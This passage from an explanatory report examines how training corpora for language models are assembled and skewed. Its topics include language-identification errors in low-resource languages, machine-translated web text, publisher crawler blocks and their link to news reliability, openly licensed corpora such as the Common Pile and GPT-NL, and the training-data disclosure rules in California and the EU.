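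GlotLID's training data for many rare languages is almost entirely religious text, and the model tends to pick out religious pages when sorting the web. A page of scripture in such a language is probably more likely to be included in a corpus than a football report in the same language.

### What volunteers found in five collections

Kreutzer and colleagues had 51 volunteers check 205 single-language corpora from five public collections, reading up to 100 lines from each. In 87 of the corpora, less than half of the text was usable, and 15 contained no usable text.

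| Collection | Corpora checked | Correct text, all languages equal | Correct text, weighted by size | Corpora less than half correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCAligned | 65 | 29% | 54% | 44 |
| WikiMatrix | 20 | 24% | 51% | 19 |
| ParaCrawl | 21 | 76% | 83% | 4 |
| mC4 | 48 | 72% | 93% | 9 |
| OSCAR | 51 | 87% | 99% | 11 |

Weighting each language by the amount of its text makes the collections look much better, which helps explain why few people had noticed the problem. A developer who reads random lines from mC4 will mostly see English, Russian and other large languages, where nearly all the text is fine.

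The figure of 87 overstates the problem for chatbots, though. CCAligned, WikiMatrix and ParaCrawl consist of sentences paired with translations, and the volunteers marked a pair as wrong if the translation was wrong, even when both sentences were good text. Language models train mostly on plain text such as mC4 and OSCAR, where 20 of the 99 corpora were less than half correct. The volunteers also concentrated on the smallest languages, so these counts are not representative of each collection as a whole.

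Not every volunteer spoke the language they were checking, and some relied on dictionaries and web searches. When non-speakers repeated speakers' checks on part of CCAligned, the two groups agreed on whether a line was correct 79% of the time. That is accurate enough to spot a corpus with no usable text. Kreutzer and colleagues recommend that developers read 100 lines of any corpus before releasing it.

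Cleaning a bad corpus afterwards can remove much of its good text. When researchers ran a stronger language identifier over CCAligned, the share of correct text rose from 8% to 80% for Lingala and from 2% to 33% for Oromo. But the filter also removed half of the good sentences in each language, which probably left too few to train on.

GlotCC's developers tried to prevent these errors at the start. They extended GlotLID to more than 2,000 labels, including some for writing systems it doesn't support and some for common kinds of garbage, such as files decoded with the wrong character set. They then checked 20 pages, or all pages if there were fewer, from each of 653 languages in their corpus. On average, 93% of the pages were in the right language, and for at least half of the languages every page was.

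Those results are probably slightly too high, partly because the developers were checking their own work. They didn't speak most of the languages, so they looked for clues such as language codes, flags and postal addresses, and they left out languages they couldn't identify. A page in the right language can still be useless for training, for example if it is a list of anagrams. Even so, 93% is a large improvement on the 72% in mC4, although the two audits covered different languages and used different methods.

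### Filters tuned on English

Once pages have a language label, quality rules filter out the poor ones. Many of these rules are based on English. Chinese words have fewer characters on average than English ones and German words have more, so a limit on average word length that suits English can discard good pages in either language. Another common rule requires a page to contain a few very frequent words, such as "the". German has several words for "the", including "der", "die" and "das", so a German list of the same length covers less of the language.

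FineWeb2 tries to adapt filtering rules to each language automatically. It processed 96 Common Crawl archives, from 2013 to April 2024, into 5 billion documents covering 1,868 combinations of language and script. For each language, it measured features such as line endings and word length on that language's Wikipedia. It then set some limits to remove the most extreme 10% of the Wikipedia text, and others to remove the same fraction as the English limit removes in English. However, this method treats encyclopedia articles as the model of normal writing.

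They set a separate limit on how confident the identifier had to be about a page's language. For each language, they used

limit = median confidence − standard deviation

but never went below 0.3 or above 0.9. In their tests, Arabic and Russian did best with limits above 0.8. Swahili did best at around 0.3, and even that removed almost 65% of the pages labelled Swahili. mC4 had required 0.7 for every language, which would have removed still more.

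The data for about a third of the languages still seemed to contain a lot of text in other languages. For each of these, the developers listed words that are common in that language but rare in others, and dropped pages that contained none of them unless the web address suggested the page was in that language. In a manual check of three languages, this filter raised the share of pages in the correct language by up to almost 30%.

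Penedo and colleagues trained small models on FineWeb2 and on earlier multilingual collections, and FineWeb2 gave better results in 11 of 14 languages. In some languages, a corpus that specialists had built by hand gave better results than FineWeb2. All 14 languages, which include Swahili and Telugu, have enough text to train a model and enough tests to score it. It is unknown whether the adapted rules help languages with a few hundred pages.

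### Scripture, Wikipedia and machine translation

In small languages, much of the text that remains after filtering comes from religious websites, such as those of Jehovah's Witnesses, and from Wikipedia. GlotCC's developers counted the documents from each of these sources.

| Documents in the language | Languages | Religious sites | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million or more | 12 | 0.01% | 0.1% |
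| 10,000 to 100,000 | 52 | 0.05% | 9% |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 89 | 0.3% | 27% |
| 100 to 1,000 | 145 | 6% | 29% |
| 10 to 100 | 360 | 44% | 10% |
| Under 10 | 566 | 43% | 3% |

In FineWeb2, 1,320 of the 1,868 language-script combinations get more than half of their documents from sites connected with the Bible or Wikipedia. Missionaries and Wikipedia editors are often the only people who have put much text online in a language, but the religious text used to train language identifiers probably adds to the imbalance. A model whose training text in a language is mostly scripture has few examples of people using that language to argue about prices or text a friend.

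In languages that translation software supports, much of the web text may be machine translated. Thompson, Dhaliwal and colleagues (2024), in *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated*, linked sentences in Common Crawl that were translations of each other and counted the languages in each set. They found 6.4 billion sentences in 90 languages. Translated sentences in the ten largest languages existed in 4.0 languages on average, compared with 8.6 for those in the ten smallest. Sentences that existed in eight or more languages were also worse translations than those that existed in only two, which suggests machine translation.

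The subject matter also differed. Linguists classed 22.5% of the English sentences with a single translation as conversation and opinion, compared with 40.1% of those in eight or more languages. The researchers looked up a sample from the second group and found that most came from low-effort articles on topics such as deciding to be happy or six tips for new boat owners. They think website owners produce these articles cheaply in English and have software translate them into many languages to earn advertising money. A model for a small language would then learn a lot from articles written by people who don't speak the language.

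The evidence is weakest for the smallest languages. Thompson and colleagues measured translation quality only between English, German, French, Japanese and Chinese. They could not calculate what fraction of all text in the study's 36 smallest languages was translated, so their conclusion that machine translation makes up much of the web in such languages is an extrapolation. The crawls date from 2017 to 2020, and translation software has improved since, which makes its output harder to detect but less harmful. The problem does not arise in languages that no translation program supports.

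### Giving a small language a larger share

Developers who train one model on many languages usually don't use them in their natural proportions, because the model would see too little of the small ones. A common method is to raise each language's share p of the corpus to a power α between 0 and 1 and rescale the results to add up to one:

training share of language i = pᵢ^α / Σ pⱼ^α

This is the formula for decoding at a temperature of 1/α, applied to languages instead of words, so powers below 1 help small languages.

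A corpus might have 990 billion tokens in a large language and 10 billion in a small one, and a model might train on a trillion tokens in total.

| Power α | Small language's share of training | Times the model reads each small-language text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1 |
| 0.7 | 3.9% | 3.9 |
| 0.5 | 9.1% | 9.1 |
| 0.3 | 20% | 20 |
| 0 | 50% | 50 |

At α = 0.3, the model trains on every text in the small language 20 times and on only about 81% of the text in the large one, leaving out 191 billion tokens to make room for the repeats. Because the repeats contain no new words or facts, the model learns less from each pass, and eventually it memorises particular passages instead of learning the language. Repetition also multiplies errors. If half of the small corpus is actually in another language, the model trains on those pages 20 times too.

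A chatbot answers in the language of the prompt, so extra Swahili in its training data won't make it answer English questions in Swahili. Developers can therefore aim to cover more languages without worrying much about the proportions. Proportions matter more for image generators, because extra pictures of a small group can make them draw that group too often.

FineWeb2 also repeats some documents within each language. Its developers first kept one copy of every document and recorded how many copies they had found. Their quality rules rejected a higher share than average of documents with no duplicates and of those with a very large number. The best documents had a moderate number, though the exact number depended on the language. The developers included documents from the best group ten times and those from the worst groups once, which improved the models in most of their tests. This favours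 text that appeared on several websites.

### How well models handle small languages

Kreutzer and colleagues compared their audit with the performance of M2M-124, a translation model trained on similar data. Across 21 languages, the quality of translation into English correlated with the amount of text (0.66) and with the share of text that was correct (0.44). It correlated most strongly with the product of the two, the number of correct sentences (0.73). For translation from English, the correlation with the number of correct sentences was 0.80.

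These correlations also suggest that transfer, in which a model uses in one language what it has learned from another, did not close the gap. If transfer from English and other large languages had done so, the amount of text in a language would hardly have affected the results. However, M2M-124 is an old model, and 21 languages is a small sample.

Ortiz Suarez and colleagues provide a narrow comparison for newer models. They asked OpenAI's models to name the language of texts from several test sets, including scripture, social media and web pages.

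| Model | 76 widely supported languages | African languages | 1,351 languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 89.0 | 57.3 | 62.0 |
| GPT-5 | 91.8 | 66.6 | 70.3 |
| GlotLID | 93.5 | 90.6 | 90.0 |

GPT-5 narrowed the gap in language identification between African and widely supported languages from about 32 points to 25. GlotLID, which needs far less computing power, still did much better on the African languages, although it had an advantage because both its training data and the test included Bible text. Identifying a language is also a different skill from answering questions in it, so a model may understand a Bantu language fairly well and still confuse it with a neighbouring one.

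There is little direct evidence of how much transfer helps the smallest languages. The FineWeb2 developers trained a separate model for each language to keep other languages from affecting the results. GlotCC's developers trained no models because most minority languages lack tests for evaluating them. Elizabeth Kelly of Anthropic acknowledged to the Associated Press that the company's products "lag in many African languages in particular" (Pollard, 2026, *Gates Foundation launches coalition to build more representative language data sets*).

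### Collecting speech and text on purpose

Better identifiers and filters can only find text that people have already put online, so the alternative is to ask speakers for more. In September 2026, 60 organisations, including Google, Microsoft, Anthropic, the OpenAI Foundation and the African research network Masakhane, committed to a five-year goal. The goal, according to the Gates Foundation's *Global organizations announce five-year goal to help more than 3 billion people* (2026), is to enable an estimated 3.4 billion people whose languages are underrepresented in current models to use AI "in their own language and voice". The partners plan to build open datasets, tests to measure progress, and working tools.

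Each partner decides what to contribute, and the coalition is still working out its governance. It has not yet decided how well a tool must work before a speaker counts as able to use it, so it cannot yet measure progress. Counting people also favours larger languages, because one language with 50 million speakers adds as much to the total as 5,000 languages with 10,000 speakers each. If money is short, the coalition would best reach 3.4 billion people by leaving most of the world's 7,000 languages until last.

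Google has funded Project Vaani, which aims to record more than 150,000 hours of speech across every district of India. India has roughly 800 districts, so an even split would give each nearly 200 hours. Local partners make the recordings in the field, partly to capture dialects within each language. Because the project samples from a list of places instead of web pages, it can include people who never write online. The plan resembles a stratified survey with districts as strata, although the result still depends on who agrees to speak in each one. A text model can learn from the recordings only after they are transcribed.

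Other projects rely on volunteers. *Africa's AI challenge* (Barker, 2026) reports that Togo has asked its citizens to send in texts, recordings and translations. An open call is cheap, but the people who respond are likely to be more educated and better connected than the average speaker. For a language with almost no text online, this bias matters less than it would in an opinion poll, because even a skewed sample of everyday speech adds language that scripture lacks.

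The Coalition on Digital Impact (CODI), another signatory, has tried to define what data a language needs. Its framework, *A New Framework to Help Every Language Thrive in AI*, introduces a "minimum viable dataset", which depends on the community's goal. Making a language searchable takes the least data, a translation tool takes more, and a chatbot takes the most. The framework also covers whether the data represents the culture accurately and whether the community controls it. CODI separately called on the technology companies in the coalition to test their systems on low-resource languages, which would supply some of the missing scores.

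### Consent and ownership

Crawlers collect text without asking the people who wrote it. Pollard reports that E.M. Lewis-Jong, who runs the Mozilla Data Collective, a platform where communities can share data on their own terms, calls this the "original sin" of AI training. The objection is stronger for a small language than for English, because a few websites or one archive of recordings may hold most of the existing material.

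The coalition promises consent, local ownership and "data sovereignty", meaning a community's control over its data. The Gates Foundation's *Ensuring AI speaks everyone's language* also promises open licences that let every developer use the shared data. These promises can conflict, because once a community has released recordings under an open licence, it usually can't stop a company from using them in a product the community dislikes, or make the company share the profits. The Digital Public Goods Alliance's *AI CoP Discussion Paper* notes that open Indigenous-language datasets may perpetuate exploitation because the resources for building AI are so unequally distributed.

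Open data helps small local developers, who can't afford to collect everything themselves, but a company with large data centres can do more with the same recordings. A community could reasonably choose a restrictive licence, or refuse to share data at all, and accept that models will be worse at its language. Developers should not fill the resulting gap in the data by scraping.

### What translation leaves out

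Translating English text is the cheapest way to produce more text in a small language. *Beyond English Centric AI* (2024), a brief from the Center for Democracy and Technology, criticises technology companies for relying mostly on machine-translated text, overlooking cultural context and involving local communities too little. CODI's framework makes the same objection: "Translation is not representation".

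The effect of translation depends on its direction. Google DeepMind's models benefited from captions translated into English because the pictures still came from around the world. Translating English web pages into Shona, by contrast, produces Shona text about weddings, laws and jokes that still come mostly from English-speaking countries.

Common tests can miss gaps in a model's knowledge of local subjects. FLORES, a standard test for translation and language identification, consists of sentences from English-language Wikimedia sites that professionals translated into about 200 languages. A model can do well on it without knowing anything about subjects that only Shona speakers write about.

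That is good enough for some purposes. Instructions for storing a vaccine are the same in every language, and much of what the coalition wants to deliver to farmers, teachers and health workers is information of this kind. But the model also has to interpret what users say. Pollard cites a Gates Foundation warning that when a pregnant woman in Malawi says her water has broken, a model might translate this into English as having "thrown away water". Software that translates word for word from English would not produce the local idiom that a good human translator would use, so a model trained on its output could reproduce all the medical advice and still fail to recognise that she is in labour.

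## Publisher blocks and openly licensed corpora: selection by permission

Website owners can influence what enters a training corpus by refusing AI crawlers. Some developers train only on text whose owners have given permission in advance. This excludes pages whose owners have expressed no preference, which a developer who only honours refusals could still use.

### How a website refuses

Most refusals are in a site's robots.txt file, where the owner lists crawlers by name, such as GPTBot (OpenAI), ClaudeBot (Anthropic) or CCBot (Common Crawl), and states what each may not visit. Owners therefore have to know the names. Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024), in *Consent in Crisis*, found that 4.5% of websites had barred crawler names that Anthropic doesn't recognise but had not barred ClaudeBot.

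A site's terms of use can set finer conditions than a robots.txt file, such as allowing research but not commercial use. The terms may help an owner in court, but most crawlers don't read them. Terms and robots.txt rules also often differ, for example when a site's terms forbid crawling but it has no robots.txt file.

Compliance with robots.txt is voluntary, so some sites refuse to send pages to AI crawlers. In *Is Misinformation More Open?*, Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2025) requested pages under the names of AI crawlers and found that 16.9% of reputable news sites refused both of the Anthropic names they tried. Such blocks stop only crawlers that give their real names. Since July 2025, Cloudflare, which delivers pages for many websites, has asked owners of new domains whether to block AI crawlers. These blocks don't appear in robots.txt, so surveys that read only those files miss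 them.

Cloudflare also introduced the content signal, a line in robots.txt that can allow search engines but forbid AI training without naming any crawler. Such signals matter legally in the European Union, where developers may mine text they can lawfully access unless the rightholder has objected in a machine-readable form (Lawenda, 2026, *Who sets the consent signal?*).

### How fast refusals grew

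Longpre and colleagues examined about 14,000 domains that had supplied text to C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma. These were the 2,000 largest suppliers to each corpus and a random sample of 10,000 domains. They recovered copies of each site's robots.txt and terms dating from January 2016 to April 2024. They counted text as restricted if its site completely barred at least one crawler run by an AI developer or web archive on their list.

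By this measure, about 1% of the text in the three corpora was restricted in mid-2023 and 5–7% in April 2024. Among the largest suppliers, the share rose from under 3% to 20–33% in a year. The rise began just after OpenAI announced GPTBot and explained how to block it. News sites changed most. Among the largest suppliers, the restricted share of text from news sites rose from 3% to nearly 45%.

The measure overstates the loss for any one developer. Among C4's largest sources, sites that barred OpenAI held 25.9% of the text, those that barred Common Crawl held 13.3%, and those that barred Meta held 4.1%. But terms of use restricted about 45% of all the text in C4, far more than robots.txt did.

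Later surveys found more refusals, mostly on popular sites.

| Websites | Date | Refusal counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 most visited worldwide | September 2025 | GPTBot barred | 25.2% |
| Million most visited worldwide | September 2025 | GPTBot barred | 10.6% |
| Reputable news sites | May 2025 | Any AI crawler barred | nearly 60% |
| Czech sites | October 2026 | Any opt-out from AI training | 3.82% |
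| German sites | October 2026 | Any opt-out from AI training | 0.70% |

The first two rows are from *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025), the third is from Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues, and the last two are from Lawenda, who crawled 3.4 million sites in five countries. The figure for reputable news sites had been 23% in September 2023. *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (2025) reports that about 75% of the publishers in its sample had blocked an OpenAI crawler at some point, compared with fewer than 10% of the top retailers.

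The Czech opt-out rate is higher than the German one mainly because of Shoptet, a company that hosts online shops. In August or September 2026, Shoptet added a content signal against AI training to its customers' files, and that setting accounts for 78% of Czech opt-outs. Without it, the Czech rate would be 0.84%. Where owners have to turn on an opt-out themselves, at most 2.1% do. An opt-out may therefore reflect an owner's choice of shop software more than an opinion about AI. The Shoptet signal doesn't block Common Crawl's crawler, so it affects only developers who check for it.

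Surveys based on Common Crawl also miss many opt-outs, because a site that bars CCBot rarely gets into the archive. Lawenda drew 10,000 domains at random from the official Slovak register. Of those that responded, 4.30% opted out, compared with 2.94% of those Common Crawl had recorded. A survey limited to Common Crawl's list would have missed about a third of the Slovak opt-outs.

### Which news sites refuse

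Bouchaud and Ramaciotti compared the robots.txt files of 3,668 news outlets with ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, which grades outlets by hand for factual reliability and political leaning. They found that 34.2% of the outlets barred GPTBot.

| Rating of the outlet | Share that barred GPTBot |
|---|---|
| High factual reporting | 55.4% |
| Mixed factual reporting | 8.4% |
| Low factual reporting | 3.7% |
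| Politically neutral | 58.0% |
| Left-leaning | 19.6% |
| Right-leaning | 4.1% |

The study also used an existing measure of political leaning that doesn't depend on anyone's judgment of a site's content. It matches Twitter accounts to US voter records and scores websites by whether registered Democrats or Republicans shared them. Among 15,200 of these sites, 18.5% of those with a balanced audience barred GPTBot, compared with about 7% of those shared mostly by one party. In September 2022, before ChatGPT's release, the two groups barred Common Crawl's crawler at about the same low rate.

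Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues found a similar gap, with 60.0% of reputable sites and 9.1% of misinformation sites barring at least one AI crawler. They used ratings from the same organisation, so this isn't fully independent confirmation. The outlets may not be independent of each other either. If a newspaper chain uses one robots.txt file for all its titles, a single decision is counted once for each title, as with Shoptet's default for Czech shops.

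Such a gap could change the makeup of a corpus. Suppose reliable and unreliable outlets each publish half of the news, and every crawler obeys publishers' blocks. If 55.4% of reliable outlets and 3.7% of unreliable ones block crawlers, the reliable outlets' share of the remaining news falls from 50% to 32% (44.6 / (44.6 + 96.3)).

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti looked for this shift in FineWeb, a corpus filtered from Common Crawl. Between the 2020 and 2025 releases, the share of text from outlets with high factual reporting fell from 0.46% to 0.26%. The share from strongly partisan sites, as judged by their audiences, rose from 27.7% to 31.0%. The researchers don't infer that blocking caused the change. Common Crawl's choice of pages also varies from year to year, and the partisan sites may have published more.

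The size of the shift also can't be estimated from the reported figures, which are inconsistent but all show the same direction. The results section, using the outlet ratings, reports that partisan content grew by 18.6% on the left and 28.8% on the right, while the discussion gives 54.6% and 43.5% for a comparison of the periods before and after 2023. Partisan content is also reported as 47% of the 2025 release, based on the outlet ratings, but that can't be a share of the whole corpus, since most of the web isn't news.

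### What can offset a block

The study measured refusals and the contents of a corpus but didn't train or test any model. Older copies, among other things, could weaken the effect on models. A newspaper that barred Common Crawl in 2024 may still have earlier articles in older archives, which developers continue to use. More than 20% of the FineWeb-Edu text collected before 2024 came from pages that were closed to Common Crawl by August 2025. The loss therefore falls mostly on recent reporting. For *Apertus* (2025), an open language model, developers instead checked each site's robots.txt in January 2025 and removed text from sites that objected, going back to 2013.

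Licence deals can also restore access for particular companies. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that the *Wall Street Journal*, *The Times*, *Bild*, the *Washington Post* and *Le Monde* allowed OpenAI's crawlers but barred others. A robots.txt file doesn't show what the contract permits or how much of the text goes into training. All five are large publishers in rich countries. Small local papers are less likely to get a deal, so licensing could create its own skew.

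Other sites also republish the news. Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025), in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, removed from FineWeb-Edu every site that barred AI crawlers in January 2025, which cut the text by 8%. Documents that shared a run of 50 tokens with a *New York Times* article made up 0.354% of the full corpus and 0.267% of the reduced one, a drop of only about a quarter.

The reduced corpus had a smaller share of news and science and a larger share of personal blogs, but its mix of topics otherwise hardly changed. Fan and colleagues trained models of 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens from each version, so the comparison tests the mix of text rather than the amount. On ten tests of general knowledge and reasoning, the models averaged 42.5% with the full corpus and 42.8% with the reduced one. Removing another 1,158 news sites gave an average of 42.6%.

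The small rise is probably noise. It comes from a single test, on which the score rose from 52.2% to 57.5%. Without that test, the model trained on the reduced corpus scores slightly lower (41.1% against 41.4%). It was also worse at facts from tables and lists and at rejecting claims written to mislead. In a longer run, restoring the medical sites that had opted out raised the score on questions about biomedical research from 61.4% to 63.0%.

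These results suggest that developers could honour refusals with little loss of general ability, at least in small models and at 2025 levels of blocking. They don't test the political prediction, because none of the benchmarks measured whether a model's answers had become more partisan. A corpus can lose half of its reliable news with little effect on benchmark scores if news was only a small part of it.

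### The Common Pile

Most pages have no statement about reuse, so including only pages that give permission changes a corpus far more than excluding those that refuse it. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) describes a collection of 30 English-language sources that are either out of copyright or licensed for anyone to use, change and share for any purpose. Licences that forbid commercial use or changes don't qualify. The team also rejected sources where someone other than the copyright holder might have attached the licence, a common problem on YouTube.

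The raw collection is 7.6 terabytes, and 1.8 terabytes remained after cleaning. Patents make up 36% of the cleaned text, because the US government publishes them without copyright. News makes up about 0.01%. Patents are repetitive and oddly worded, so the team used only a quarter of them in training and repeated many better sources six times.

The table compares the results with C4, using Longpre and colleagues' estimates of which kinds of website C4's text came from. The categories don't match exactly, and a website can belong to more than one, so only the large differences are meaningful.

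| Kind of text | C4 | Common Pile, cleaned | Common Pile, as used in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| News | 11.5% | 0.01% | 0.04% |
| Scholarly | 3.1% | 19% | 34% |
| Government, law and patents | 0.9% | 43% | 8.5% |
| Encyclopedias and wikis | 3.5% | 4% | 10% |
| Forums and social media | 5.1% | 7% | 20% |

Selecting text by permission has replaced a skew towards blogs, shops and news with one towards people who give their writing away as part of their job or hobby. Universities and research funders often require open licences, and US federal employees' official writing has no copyright. Newspapers that sell subscriptions have a strong reason not to license their articles openly. Even the forum text comes mostly from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and from programmers' discussions on GitHub.

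Kandpal and colleagues' estimate that about half of the Common Pile dates from 2020 or later is a poor guide to the text a model learns from. The estimate leaves out court decisions and old books, and computer code makes up 63% of the raw collection but only 14% of the cleaned text. Books in the public domain, many of them from before 1929, make up 7% of the cleaned text and 2% of the training mixture. The mixture therefore has only a small tilt towards old writing, though it has a large one towards technical writing.

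### How a model trained on permitted text performs

The team trained Comma, a 7-billion-parameter model, on a trillion tokens of this mixture. Meta had also trained its first LLaMA model of that size on a trillion tokens, mostly unlicensed.

| Test | Comma | LLaMA 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Academic and professional knowledge (MMLU) | 42.4 | 34.8 |
| Writing short programs (HumanEval) | 36.5 | 19.9 |
| Choosing how an everyday scene continues (HellaSwag) | 62.6 | 76.2 |
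| Practical common sense (PIQA) | 70.8 | 77.2 |
| Average of 11 tests | 54.7 | 53.4 |

Comma did better on tasks where scholarly text and code help and worse on everyday situations, which matches the sources it was trained on. Kandpal and colleagues cite earlier work showing that HellaSwag scores depend heavily on personal blogs, tutorials, and text about hobbies and sport, all of which are scarce in the Common Pile.

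LLaMA dates from 2023, so matching it is a modest achievement, and the two models differ in more than their data. The team made a better comparison by training smaller models with one recipe on 28 billion tokens from each corpus. The model trained on the Comma mixture averaged 40.8%, against 43.7% for FineWeb. It was level with FineWeb on school science and slightly ahead on MMLU, but scored 39.9% against 48.2% on HellaSwag, so knowledge tests alone would not show the disadvantage of using only permitted text.

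The cleaned collection is also limited in size, at roughly 460 billion tokens. Qwen3 8B, a Chinese model that averaged 71.3 on the same 11 tests, was trained on 36 trillion. Training on the permitted text repeatedly can't add subjects it lacks.

### GPT-NL and the hope of less bias

GPT-NL is a publicly funded Dutch project to build a language model from lawfully obtained text. Its public corpus, which van Oort, Brinkkemper and colleagues (2026) describe in *GPT-NL Public Corpus*, contains 36 billion tokens of Dutch, 207 billion of English, 48 billion of German and Danish, and 232 billion of code.

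The licensing rule is stricter than the Common Pile's. It excludes text, including Wikipedia, whose licence requires adapted versions to carry the same licence, because a court might treat a language model as an adaptation of its training data. To partly replace Wikipedia, the team turned facts from Wikidata into Dutch sentences and had a language model rewrite them.

| Source of the Dutch text | Tokens | Share |
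|---|---|---|
| Municipal council documents | 14.1 billion | 39% |
| Other government, parliamentary and legal text | 10.5 billion | 29% |
| YouTube transcripts translated into Dutch | 6.2 billion | 17% |
| Libraries and archives | 4.1 billion | 11% |
| Sentences made from Wikidata | 1.3 billion | 4% |
| Openly licensed web pages | 0.04 billion | 0.1% |

More than two thirds of the Dutch text is official. Most of what remains is at least a century old or comes from videos in English or Spanish, so it contains little informal writing by living Dutch people. About three quarters of the English text consists of older works in the public domain. The web share is tiny because the team checked licences by hand. An automatic search of seven Common Crawl archives found 2.8 billion tokens of Dutch on pages that appeared to have some kind of open licence, but only about 40 million passed the stricter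 rules and the manual check.

Van Oort and colleagues write that they "hope to reduce the amount of harmful bias and offensive content" by choosing mostly curated and moderated sources. They also read samples from each source, removed harmful language with a filter, and planned to repeat risky sources less often in training. They adjusted their language filters for each source, partly to avoid discarding Dutch dialects.

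But they don't report measuring bias in the corpus or in a model trained on it, or comparing the corpus with Dutch web text. They also acknowledge that the archives contain a lot of harmful content, which they kept for its historical value. Leaving out Reddit and most of the web probably reduces the number of insults, which addresses prejudice in the content but could make sampling bias worse. Court rulings, for example, use polite language but describe people mainly as parties to disputes or as defendants. No one has measured how often a model trained on this corpus would describe a given group that way.

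GPT-NL's model also learns from text outside the public corpus. Under agreements with Dutch news publishers and other partners, the project added about 25 billion Dutch tokens, roughly 40% of the Dutch text before any weighting. This text supplies the recent reporting that open licences rarely cover. Outsiders can't check how far it balances the council minutes, because the project releases only a description of it.

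## Closed training sets: what disclosure laws and tokenizers reveal

GPT-NL withholds part of its training text, but the companies behind the most widely used models withhold almost everything. Outsiders therefore can't count whose pages are in these corpora, as they have done for C4 and its open successors. Knowing the sources wouldn't be enough either. The companies mix crawled pages with licensed archives, users' conversations, text by paid experts and text by other models. A group's share of such a mixture is

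share = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₖsₖ

where s is the group's share of each source and w is the weight of that source in training. Suppose that 1% of a company's crawled text is about Africa, along with 6% of its licensed text and 3% of its AI-generated text. Africa's share of the whole could then be anywhere between 1% and 6%. Even an auditor with a perfect sample of each source would need the weights, which the companies don't publish.

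### California's list of 12 items

California's AB 2013, which took effect on January 1, 2026, requires developers of generative AI systems to post a "high-level summary" of their training data. It applies to systems released since January 2022 and offered to the state's residents. The law firm Goodwin's guide, *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026), lists the 12 items the summary must cover. They include the datasets' sources or owners, the number and types of data points, and how the developer cleaned the data and when it collected them. The developer must also disclose whether it used copyrighted works, personal information or AI-generated data.

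None of the 12 items concerns languages, countries or groups of people. The item on sources could help, because outsiders could audit any public dataset that a developer named. But the law doesn't define "high-level", as the law firm Crowell & Moring notes in *California’s AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026* (2025), and developers have interpreted the term loosely.

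OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* consists of five short paragraphs. It mentions public data, partners' data, data from users and trainers, and synthetic data, amounting to "trillions of tokens", but doesn't name any language, country or dataset. Anthropic's disclosure is longer and follows the law's list of required disclosures, but Goodwin found that it doesn't name any datasets either.

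In *Why is Anthropic's training data disclosure AI-generated?*, Johnston objects to Anthropic's statement that it trains on "billions of tokens". Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens in 2024, so Claude's true number is probably thousands of times larger than a reader would assume. Johnston also points out that the disclosure doesn't mention Anthropic's project to buy and scan printed books. If Anthropic trained on those books, they could have changed the mix considerably, because books and the web represent different writers. He still thinks the disclosure may be the best from any leading company.

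California's AI training-transparency law contains no penalty or enforcement mechanism of its own, according to the law firm Davis+Gilbert. Elon Musk's company xAI sued the state's attorney general just before the law took effect. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to block the law while the case proceeds, because xAI had relied on "generalizations and hypotheticals" (quoted in Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law*, 2026). xAI appealed, and the appeal was still pending in July.

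### The EU's official template

The EU's AI Act has required a public summary of training content since August 2, 2025. The duty applies to every provider of a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, including providers of open models. Unlike California, the EU supplies a form, which is in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). These are the items that bear most on who is represented:

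| Required information | What a complete answer would reveal |
|---|---|
| Amount of text, in one of three bands | Very little, since the middle band runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens |
| Languages, especially the EU's official ones | Which languages are present, but not their shares |
| Regional or demographic features, where "readily available" | Whatever the developer has already measured |
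| Public datasets that exceed 3% of the public data of their kind | Names of datasets that outsiders could audit |
| The top 10% of crawled domains by amount of content | The main sources of the crawled text |

The domain list would be the most useful disclosure. A few domains usually supply most of a web corpus, as in the open replica of WebText, so the top 10% of domains would probably cover most of a company's crawled text. Researchers could look up those sites in Common Crawl and estimate their languages and host countries. They still couldn't estimate the composition of the whole corpus, because the European Commission doesn't require "the exact mix and composition of data sources".

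The Commission hopes the summaries will help companies that build on a model judge how diverse its data are, and so protect cultural diversity and prevent discrimination. But a developer that has never counted the countries or groups in its data has nothing "readily available" to report. The form's section on filtering covers the removal of illegal content and explicitly excludes data selection that makes a model more capable. A developer could therefore use a quality filter that discards nearly every page by a home inspector without having to describe it there.

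The EU's AI Office has been able to enforce the rule since August 2, 2026. It can demand corrections and impose fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

### What OpenAI and Google disclosed

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is dated the day before the model's release in the EU. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), which covers the Gemini 3 Pro family, is dated more than seven months after the first of those models came out.

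| | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Google, Gemini 3 Pro family |
|---|---|---|
| Languages | "Strong English coverage", with "substantial representation" of EU and other languages | "A breadth of languages", "representative of the internet in general" |
| Regions | An aim of broad geographic coverage | No description |
| Public datasets named | Common Crawl | None |
| Crawled domains named | None | None |
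| Kinds of website | Research, patents, law, government, document sharing, community sites, regional portals | Education, government, law, research |
| Filtering | Quality, safety, duplicates, personal information, pirate sites | Quality, safety, duplicates, pornography, violence |

Google's phrase about the internet is hard to test because the two main estimates of English's share of the web differ by a factor of more than two, and a corpus that matched either one could be called "representative". Google also doesn't say whether the phrase describes its data before or after quality filtering, which can change the mix a great deal.

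OpenAI doesn't specify which Common Crawl archives it used, which matters because some countries' shares of the archive have changed abruptly from year to year. OpenAI says it collected its own crawled data from March 2013 to May 2026, although the company didn't exist until 2015 and told Californians that it began collecting data in about 2018. The 2013 start date presumably covers pages that someone else had collected.

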